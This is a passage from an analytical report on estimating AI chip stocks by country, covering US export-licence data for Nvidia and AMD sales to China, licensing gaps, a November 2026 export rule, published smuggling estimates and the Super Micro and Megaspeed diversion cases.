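The most useful disclosure so far came on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence data for Nvidia and AMD chips covering December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868. The committee also says that some applications relied on companies that may have been smuggling fronts.

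The 3.4 million chips requested equal about a third of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025, even if each chip counts as only one H100e. The figure counts requests by the customer's nationality, which may not match where the chips would have gone. The same disclosure includes 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in South-East Asia. If the 3.4 million includes them, only about 2.3 million chips were for China itself, and BIS approved 39 per cent of those, compared with 26 per cent of the total.

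BIS returned those overseas applications without action, which fits the rules at the time. ArentFox Schiff note that BIS still presumed it would deny H200s to companies headquartered in China. Since the new policy allowed case-by-case review for exports to China, the presumption probably applied to those companies' sites elsewhere. Alibaba could therefore get a licence more easily for a site in Hangzhou than for one in Johor.

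Press accounts of the records name the buyers and, in most cases, the chip designer. The table combines the entries in Mathur with the company totals in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. It counts subsidiaries with their parent companies. Where Mathur describes an amount as similar to 75,000, the table uses 75,000.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Designer not given |
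|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | |
| Baidu | | | 43,000 |
| BYD | | | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | | | 358,088 |
| Total | 249,780 | 225,000 | 405,088 |

The figure 75,000 recurs, which suggests a limit for each buyer and designer. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all they requested. At the typical H100 price used earlier, Alibaba's request was worth about $27 billion.

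Between 250,000 and 655,000 of the approved chips were therefore Nvidia's. The upper figure assumes that all the chips without a named designer were Nvidia's. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3, because the MI325X has a total processing performance of around 20,900, compared with the H100's 15,800. The approvals therefore total between 950,000 and 1.08 million H100e. An analyst who mistook them for deliveries would add about a million H100e to China's stock.

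Mathur reports that the export-licence records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". The committee published that status in November, but it describes the position in May, the last month in the data. Some chips had shipped by November.

### From approvals to deliveries

By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

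By then the main obstacle was in China, where each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, the first large deliveries to the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was licensed to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. That maximum is a third higher than the largest Nvidia entries in the House data, so press figures for licences need as much checking as those for deliveries.

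Nvidia's accounts give a better measure of sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the company earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips sold to China. Dividing that by Epoch AI's 2024 price range for H100s and H200s, $25,000 to $32,000, which is the nearest substitute for the actual price, gives 75,000 to 96,000 chips. Chinese buyers may have paid less because the chip was two generations old, or more if Nvidia passed on the 25 per cent tariff. With the wider range of reported H100 prices, $20,000 to $40,000, the estimate is 60,000 to 120,000 chips.

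The $2.4 billion revenue figure covers every licensed product of the Hopper generation, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out, but Eastland and Ford attribute all of it to the H200. The H20 is also a Hopper chip and costs much less. If it made up part of the sales, Nvidia sold more chips than the calculation gives, but they had less computing power.

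| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Nvidia and AMD chips approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| Approved chips after removing AMD's | 250,000 to 655,000 |
| Nvidia chips sold in the quarter to October 2026 | 75,000 to 96,000 |

Nvidia's sales in that quarter were therefore between 11 and 38 per cent of its approvals up to May. The range is wide mainly because the split between Nvidia and AMD is unclear. Uncertainty about the price adds much less. Approvals after May would lower the percentage. Forkast reports that in July BIS cleared ZTE Kangxun, a telecoms company, and Maginfra, a server maker, to buy H200s.

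Licensed sales to China in the previous quarter add little to the total. Eastland and Ford say that they came to less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the October quarter, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales was 2.2 per cent of that revenue, which puts the revenue at about $109 billion. If revenue was no higher in the previous quarter, licensed sales were below $1.1 billion, or at most 44,000 chips at $25,000 each. The two quarters together then account for no more than about 140,000 chips. Applying Commerce's old rule of thumb that exporters use half their licences would have given 125,000 to 327,000, so the rule is a poor way to estimate deliveries from approvals.

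Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At Epoch AI's prices, they would be worth $15 billion to $19 billion, several times what Nvidia had earned from all licensed sales. If the report is right, Nvidia must therefore still have owned most of them. That is plausible, because Tom's Hardware had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

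The 600,000 is harder to reconcile with the licence data because it is close to the maximum number of Nvidia chips that could have been approved. Nearly all the approvals without a named designer would have to be for Nvidia chips, unless BIS approved many more after May. Some of the chips may have been destined for Hong Kong but stored elsewhere. Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse count towards Hong Kong's stock, not yet the mainland's. Until a second source, such as Hong Kong's import figures or US exports of foreign goods, confirms where the chips are, it would be unwise to add 600,000 H100e to either stock.

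On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales guidance, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She gave no reason. The remaining licences may stay valid for years, but an analyst should assume no further licensed deliveries from Nvidia unless it resumes sales. Chips that had already arrived still count towards the national stock. AMD's deliveries need a separate estimate because the halt doesn't apply to them.

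### Which destinations needed a licence

The House data cover only Chinese customers. For other countries, an analyst first has to know whether exporters needed a licence at the time, because a lack of records may mean only that no licence was required. The table shows how the requirement changed. It draws mainly on Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* and Morrison Foerster.

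| Date | Change in the requirement | What the licence files still missed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips to China | Weaker chips designed for China; nearly all other destinations |
| Late 2023 | More chip models; several Middle Eastern countries; foreign branches of companies with headquarters in China | The H20; most of South-East Asia |
| January 2025 | A worldwide requirement, with compliance due from May | Most shipments, because the government announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
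| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | Other countries, as before |
| November 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil; data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chips that had already arrived; most shipments to other countries |

Even the licence records for China have large gaps, because whether an export needs a licence depends on the chip as well as the destination. The October 2022 rule used performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed the H800 to fall below them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule to capture more chips, after which Nvidia sold the H20 without a licence until the US government intervened in April 2025. China bought H20s in very large numbers, so licence records would miss much of its openly imported stock even if BIS published them all.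 Nvidia's revenue is a better source for that period.

The worldwide requirement of January 2025 is the easiest to misread. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which companies generally had to comply. Days before that date, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Someone relying only on the published regulations would therefore expect eighteen months of licence records, most of which do not exist.

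Malaysia shows how much hardware can arrive in such a gap. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* described plans for 500 racks of 72 accelerators each, or 90,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. Aolani Cloud would own the machines and ByteDance would rent them. Exports to Malaysia typically needed no licence, and the rule about Chinese headquarters applied to the company acquiring the chips, which was Aolani. BIS might therefore have no licence record of the cluster, although it did have ByteDance's application to put H200s in its own data centre. For South-East Asia before November 2026, licence files are a better record of what Chinese companies tried to own there than of the chips in the region.

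Some shipments to countries covered by the licence requirement also lack individual licences. In October 2024 BIS introduced an authorisation for "validated end-user" data centres, which lets American exporters supply an approved foreign site without a separate licence for each order, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). One approval could cover many shipments over several years, so counting licences would make it look as if the site's imports had suddenly stopped.

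A country can also become subject to the licence requirement, or stop being subject to it, when BIS reclassifies it. The chip rules refer to country groups, and Morrison Foerster lists D:1, D:4 and D:5 as the groups to which exports need a licence. In an undated notice, BIS says it will move the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, whose members face fewer restrictions. The notice concerns drones, military goods and spacecraft, but leaving D:4 may also end the location-based requirement for AI chips. The Emirates are building very large data centres, so an analyst should check the date and effect of this change before interpreting a fall in licences as a fall in imports.

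### The rule of 19 November 2026

The newest rule fills some of these gaps. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments. Its main value for estimating stocks is that it creates records where there were none.

The first new set of records covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where exporters now need a licence to supply anyone except American companies and their subsidiaries. Exporters must report shipments to these exempt companies every month, according to ChinaTalk. If the reports state quantities and chip models, they will be better evidence than the licences, because they cover chips that have been shipped. BIS would then know more about an American cloud company's chips in Johor than about a Malaysian competitor's,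 for which it might know only the maximum number licensed. BIS could get the same information about both by making monthly reports a condition of every licence.

The second set comes from the end-use test for data centres abroad (§ 744.24 of the regulations), which applies when an exporter knows that a site will supply Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Networked sites that operate as one count together, so two linked sites that each supply Chinese customers with the equivalent of 500 H100s exceed the threshold, though neither would alone. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the machines that serve such customers. If many do, more of the smaller clusters will be missing from the licence files.

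The control also applies when an existing data centre changes its customers. A Malaysian operator that imported chips for local companies and later offered them to a Chinese company would need a licence for the change, even though no hardware crossed a border. Analysts who don't separate these licences from those for new shipments will count the same chips twice.

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. The data centres' applications should describe machines that arrived before the rule, often without any licence, and so provide part of an opening stock. The licences for the five countries cover only new shipments, and even those records will be incomplete at first because some goods already in transit qualified for a 30-day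 exemption.

Several exclusions limit what the data-centre files will contain. No licence is needed for computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests videos or products. This could leave a lot of hardware out of the files. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, whose short-video business depends on recommendations. New chips for Johor would still need a licence or a monthly report under the location test, so the recommender exclusion mainly affects information about use and about machines already there. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States.

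A third part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Until November, manufacturers and packaging companies could certify for themselves that some of these chips needed no licence. BIS has restricted this self-certification, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Licence applications for these chips would help count accelerators missing from both Nvidia's accounts and estimates of Huawei's production.

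BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, which seems low for five countries with so much construction. Either most of the hardware will go to exempt American companies, or a few licences will each cover many chips, or the forecast is too low. In the first two cases, one missing file could change a country's total by tens of thousands of accelerators.

BIS will see all of this information first. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, who help decide licence applications, will see at least part of it, and senior members of congressional committees can ask for the rest. The public will see none of it unless BIS releases totals or a committee votes to disclose it, as one did in 2021. Quarterly totals by destination and chip model would be enough for a national estimate without naming buyers. Nvidia would probably still object, because it supplies so much of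 the market that a country's total would come close to revealing its sales there.

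## Estimating what was smuggled

Smugglers do not apply for licences, and the import papers for a smuggled chip usually name a country it only passes through. Analysts therefore estimate this trade from criminal cases, press investigations and what sellers in China offer. The estimates are very uncertain, and one large case can change them by more than 100,000 H100e.

### One diverted chip, two wrong totals

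Diversion makes estimates of the stock too high for the declared country and too low for the true destination, as with chips declared for Malaysia that end up in China.

Suppose country A's records imply a stock of 500,000 H100e and country B's imply 1.5 million. If smugglers moved 100,000 H100e from A to B, the actual stocks are 400,000 and 1.6 million. The recorded figure is 25 per cent too high for A but only 6 per cent too low for B. B's actual lead is 1.2 million, while the records imply 1 million, so they understate the lead by twice the amount smuggled.

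An analyst should treat diversion as a transfer and subtract from one country whatever is added to another. The subtraction is often harder, because many sources identify China as the destination but are vague about where the chips came from. In the largest American case, prosecutors place the intermediary company in "Southeast Asia" without naming a country, so an analyst can subtract those chips from the region's total but not from that of a particular country, such as Malaysia or Thailand.

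An estimate of smuggled chips should count only those that reached the country. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. A company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that 400 A100s reached China, but officers stopped two other shipments. Of the chips in these two cases, only the 400 A100s, about 126 H100 equivalents, belong in China's stock.

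### Chips that left legal channels

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest public estimate of chip smuggling to China. It estimates the total in two ways, once from chips diverted out of legal channels outside China and once from chips resold inside it. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI collected cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had described, and left out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up 252,000 H100e. The other ten range from six chips to about 10,000.

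Epoch AI then adjusts this tally in three ways. To allow for chips that never reached China, it counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It subtracts about 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists have detected, using a middle value of about 25 per cent. The table shows these steps using the midpoint of each range.

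| Step | Super Micro | Megaspeed | Ten other cases | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged or missing | 141,000 | 111,000 | 30,000 | 282,000 |
| Assumed to have reached China | 106,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 191,000 |
| Less 20 per cent for inaccurate reports | | | | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25 per cent | | | | 612,000 |

Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a somewhat lower median for diversion, 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling investigators and journalists detect. The total in the table becomes 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent and 191,000 if they detect 80 per cent. The study's main text gives 10 and 80 per cent as the limits, but a footnote gives the upper limit as 60 per cent, which would raise the low result to 255,000.

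No direct evidence supports any particular detection rate. Epoch AI borrows from research on tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent is. It argues that detection should be more common than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the share of cases detected may differ from the share of chips detected. If large schemes are easier to notice, investigators could miss most smugglers and still find most of the chips. A 25 per cent rate implies about 459,000 undetected H100e, more than three times the total alleged in the Super Micro case. For that estimate to be right, several schemes of that size or a great many small ones would have to remain undetected.

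The detection rate is also likely to be lower for recent shipments. A lawyer quoted by Gerut says most export investigations take years to develop, so cases from 2025 may still be secret. Applying a single detection rate to both years would therefore understate smuggling in 2025 relative to 2024.

### Why the tally is neither a floor nor a ceiling

Public allegations of smuggling cover almost 300,000 H100e, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly between cases, so the total is not a confirmed minimum.

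| Case | Claim | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Figure from a plea deal |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million of servers reached China in spring 2025 | Charge; one of three defendants has pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro | Most of $2.5 billion of servers went to China | Charge, without an exact quantity |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 imported chips not found in its data centres | Press reports; a criminal investigation, but no reported charge |

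If an analyst counts only $510 million from the Super Micro case (about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate) and nothing from Megaspeed, the tally falls from 282,000 to about 59,000 H100e, with the smaller cases unchanged. The true total could be below 282,000 if the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations are largely wrong.

The true total could also be higher than the tally, which leaves out smuggling that nobody has detected or reported. The tally also goes out of date. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). If any of those shipments took place before 2026, Epoch AI's tally to the end of 2025 was too low when it was published.

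Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is higher than 300,000, but that confidence depends on its evidence from resale. If the diversion estimate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), its median and range alone imply about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### Chips on sale in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number.

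Sales per vendor are much less certain. Epoch AI generally assumes each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of its ranges for 2024 give about 75 vendors selling about 1,570 chips each, or 118,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through vendors, which raises the total to 144,000.

Epoch AI's estimate for April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, allows for larger sellers. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in those three months, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. One seller reportedly handled almost $400 million of this. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, which implies about $42,000 a chip.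 Smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so dividing a black-market total by an ordinary price overstates the number of chips.

Those 24,000 chips should not be added to the diversion tally, because some of the same machines could easily appear in both sources. Prosecutors say $510 million of the Super Micro diversions took place between late April and mid-May 2025, within the same three months, and the Financial Times named Super Micro servers as popular on the black market.

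### Combining the two sides

The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the simulated results from this estimate and the diversion estimate, giving more weight to diversion because indictments include specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range starts higher than either of the original ranges, which start at 180,000 and 230,000, because averaging lets a low result in one estimate offset a high result in the other. The calculation makes sense if the two estimates have independent errors. But both depend partly on the same press investigations, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence.

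A more cautious method would treat the two estimates as competing answers and draw each simulated result from one or the other. If both are lognormal and get similar weight, the median is about 590,000 H100e and the range is roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. The median changes little, but the low end falls by a third from 290,000, so that earlier figure is not a reliable minimum for the amount smuggled.

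Most of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate arrived in 2025. The median number of chips rises by 66 per cent, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but computing power triples, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so a mistake about the mix of models would affect the estimate of computing power more than a fairly large mistake about the number of chips. Its quarterly figures for 2024 follow H100 production with a delay of one quarter, so they are not evidence of when chips arrived.

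### The CNAS estimate for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median is lower than 660,000 mostly because it covers only one year and counts an A100 and an H100 as one chip each.

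| | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Unit of the headline figure | Chips | H100e |
| Chips in 2024: median and 90 per cent range | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| H100e in 2024: median | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Main method | Vendors and cloud companies | Vendors and reported diversions |

In Epoch AI's own like-for-like comparison for the same year, its median is 24 per cent higher than the CNAS estimate in number of chips and 54 per cent higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 per cent in the CNAS model, which includes a larger share of older A100s.

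Grunewald and Fist model two smuggling routes. In the first, small vendors sell chips in China, and the estimate uses the same multiplication that Epoch AI later adopted. In the second, one to ten Asian cloud companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. They assign a 75 per cent chance that only the vendor route operated on a large scale in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both did, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

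The CNAS range is wider partly because its model draws one average sales volume and applies it to every vendor, so sales are high or low for all vendors at once. Epoch AI's model lets sales vary between vendors and adds a smaller shock that affects them all, so large and small sellers partly offset each other in the total.

Both models depend heavily on how many more chips vendors sold than journalists have documented. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 70 vendors would have sold 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. They use about 200 as the bottom of their range instead of the middle, because reporters also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few such deals would raise the average a lot, but Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. They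 also say they focused on how smuggling could succeed and so probably understate its difficulties.

Online listings are good evidence of a market in restricted chips, but they can't reliably show its size. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese websites. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives about 98,000 chips, which seems to support a total above 100,000. But only some sellers on one website gave a quantity, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

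New reporting can change such an estimate substantially. In October 2023, the CNAS researchers put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips if smugglers made a concerted effort, less than a tenth of the figure they published in 2025. Later estimates agree with the CNAS figure partly because they share its assumptions, so they provide little independent confirmation. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 to project smuggling in 2025.

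### What searches of documents find

Researchers can also search for individual chips in customs and procurement records. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS found in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, would contain about 475 chips at the typical H100 price used earlier, or fewer if the value includes whole servers. C4ADS also found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. Together that is about 530 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000, nearly 900 times as many.

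Much of the gap arises because the sources cover only part of the trade. The 56 chips come from contracts dated July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Unlike public universities, private companies do not publish tenders, and they probably buy most of the smuggled hardware. Trade records show a restricted chip only if someone described it accurately, and smugglers have strong reasons to describe it as something else.

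The procurement records have a different weakness: they show demand for a chip in China but not when it arrived. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a state research academy's purchase of four A100s. These could have entered China legally before October 2022, and Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese buyers may have stockpiled A100s before the ban. Another example is a university's not-yet-awarded tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. The tender shows only that the university wanted the chips, and China could import A800s legally until late 2023. An analyst who adds such chips to smuggled imports may count part of the legal stock twice.

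Larger searches have the same limits. For a New York Times investigation in 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified buyers on the US Entity List. It also found trade records of a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and export similar hardware. Costello (2026), writing for the commercial data firm WireScreen, traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Both searches help identify who buys and sells the chips, but the number of documents or companies doesn't show how many accelerators were traded.

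The small total found in documents neither supports nor refutes the models, since a search of this kind would find few chips whether smugglers had moved 50,000 or a million. To use such a search to estimate how many chips were smuggled, an analyst would need to know what share of them it finds.

One way to estimate that share is to compare two separately compiled lists of diverted shipments. Suppose customs data reveal 50, court cases reveal 100, and 5 appear on both lists. The customs search then found 5 per cent of the shipments in the court cases. If it also found 5 per cent of all diverted shipments, the total is 1,000. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. It would probably overestimate smuggling, because customs data are more likely to reveal openly described shipments and criminal investigations well-hidden ones, so the lists would overlap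 too little. Even so, the estimate would be based on chip shipments instead of a comparison with tax evasion.

### Super Micro: servers bought and servers diverted

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, an unnamed company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's servers went there, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Many press reports, including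 *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), go further than the prosecutors and describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Converting dollars into chips adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimate that $2.5 billion bought 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, implies about $31,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. At the server prices used earlier, and with equal numbers of H100s and B200s, the same amount would buy about 55,000 chips, or 97,000 H100e. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 a chip, closer to Epoch AI's price, so Epoch AI's estimate may be right. Still, the choice of price changes the estimate for the largest case by almost a third, even if every server reached China.

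On the alleged route, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer in South-East Asia. Sales files named that buyer as the end user, so an analyst relying on them would have wrongly counted every server in the buyer's country. Prosecutors say the defendants falsified those files and tried to mislead both the manufacturer's auditors and a US Commerce Department officer. If so, even a successful inspection is weak evidence of where the servers are unless inspectors confirm that the machines are genuine and working.

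On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but a plea to conspiracy does not establish that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Constantin reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court.

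Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Scannell, the company said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In August it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Megaspeed: chips imported and chips found

The Megaspeed allegation comes from comparing the company's imports with Nvidia's inventory of its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports. Epoch AI estimates that these are equivalent to 111,000 H100e, assuming most were Blackwells.

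A chip missing from an inventory could be in a warehouse, on its way to a data centre or at a site that nobody checked, rather than in China. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 cites a report that American officials found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, so some of Megaspeed's hardware was in the country but not yet in use. If Nvidia completed its inventory before the last imports arrived, those chips would also look missing even if nobody had diverted them.

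That is a real possibility, because shipments seem to have continued late into the period. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments disclosed in November 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed.

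Malaysia's records do not yet show where Speedmatrix's chips are. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, a Romanian report, the trade ministry says that the company did not need a permit to import AI chips and that the ministry has never given it one to re-export them. Malaysia has required re-export permits only since July 2025, so the chips may never have left, may have left before the rule began, or may have left without permission. Malaysian customs is investigating.

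If all 50,000 missing chips entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and then left, the estimate of its stock is too high by that number, which is 18 per cent of the 275,000 Nvidia accelerators it reportedly imported in those years. If the chips are in Malaysian warehouses, they belong in Malaysia's estimate and not in China's. Until investigators find them, an analyst should assume that between zero and 50,000 left Malaysia, and use the same number for both countries in each run of a simulation.

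The United States has confirmed that it is criminally investigating Megaspeed but had reported no charges by mid-November 2026. Megaspeed says that it complies with all laws, according to Tom's Hardware. LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the BBC's, adds that the company has opened an internal investigation. Nvidia says more generally that its partners must follow export rules strictly and that its checks have helped prosecute smugglers. It also told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. PC Gamer reports that the Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia knew of or took part in the sales the newspaper investigated.

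Officials could answer the Megaspeed question much better with a register of transfers than by comparing totals. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change location or ownership abroad within three months, giving each chip's serial number and new address. Officials could then look for 50,000 specific chips at the addresses their owner had reported. A smuggler could still file a false report, but each missing chip would have a last declared location, so an analyst would know which country's estimated stock to reduce.

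## From shipment to installed accelerator

A chip can reach its final destination country months before it does any work. The national stock includes chips in warehouses and unfinished data centres, whereas the installed stock includes only those that have power and can run. A treaty that limited possession would apply to the national stock. An analyst who wants to know how much AI work a country can do today has to estimate the installed stock from arrivals.

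### Where the time goes

If a designer sells a chip to a server maker, the delay begins with assembly and transport. Once the finished server is in the country, it may wait for a building, cooling equipment or a connection to the electricity grid. Technicians then must connect and test the racks. Much of this work happens in parallel, so the slowest part sets the delay. If the chips arrive in January, the builders finish in March and the electricity company connects the site in June, the chips wait five months.

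Epoch AI's working assumption is that one quarter passes between a chip's sale and its deployment. It applies this delay to every company and country, though real delays must vary a good deal. An analyst who starts from import records should use a shorter delay, because an imported server has already been assembled and shipped.

Satellite images show how long some buildings at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, took to start operating once they were fully or nearly built. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Building 1 was structurally complete by 24 February 2025 and operating by 11 June, three and a half months later. Building 5 was almost complete on 12 May 2026 and operating by 18 August. Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until May 2026, nearly 15 months later. In March 2026 the cooling towers were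 in place but gave off no water vapour, and a crane still stood over the building.

These dates show when the chips could first have run, but not how long they had been idle. Huawei may have delivered the accelerators for Building 4 just before it opened. If they had arrived in February 2025, they would have sat idle for more than a year.

The largest reported stores of unused chips since 2025 are the result of export controls.

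| Chips | Date | Reported number | How to count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia had made when the United States blocked their sale | April 2025 | 600,000 to 700,000 | Stock of the country that stored them |
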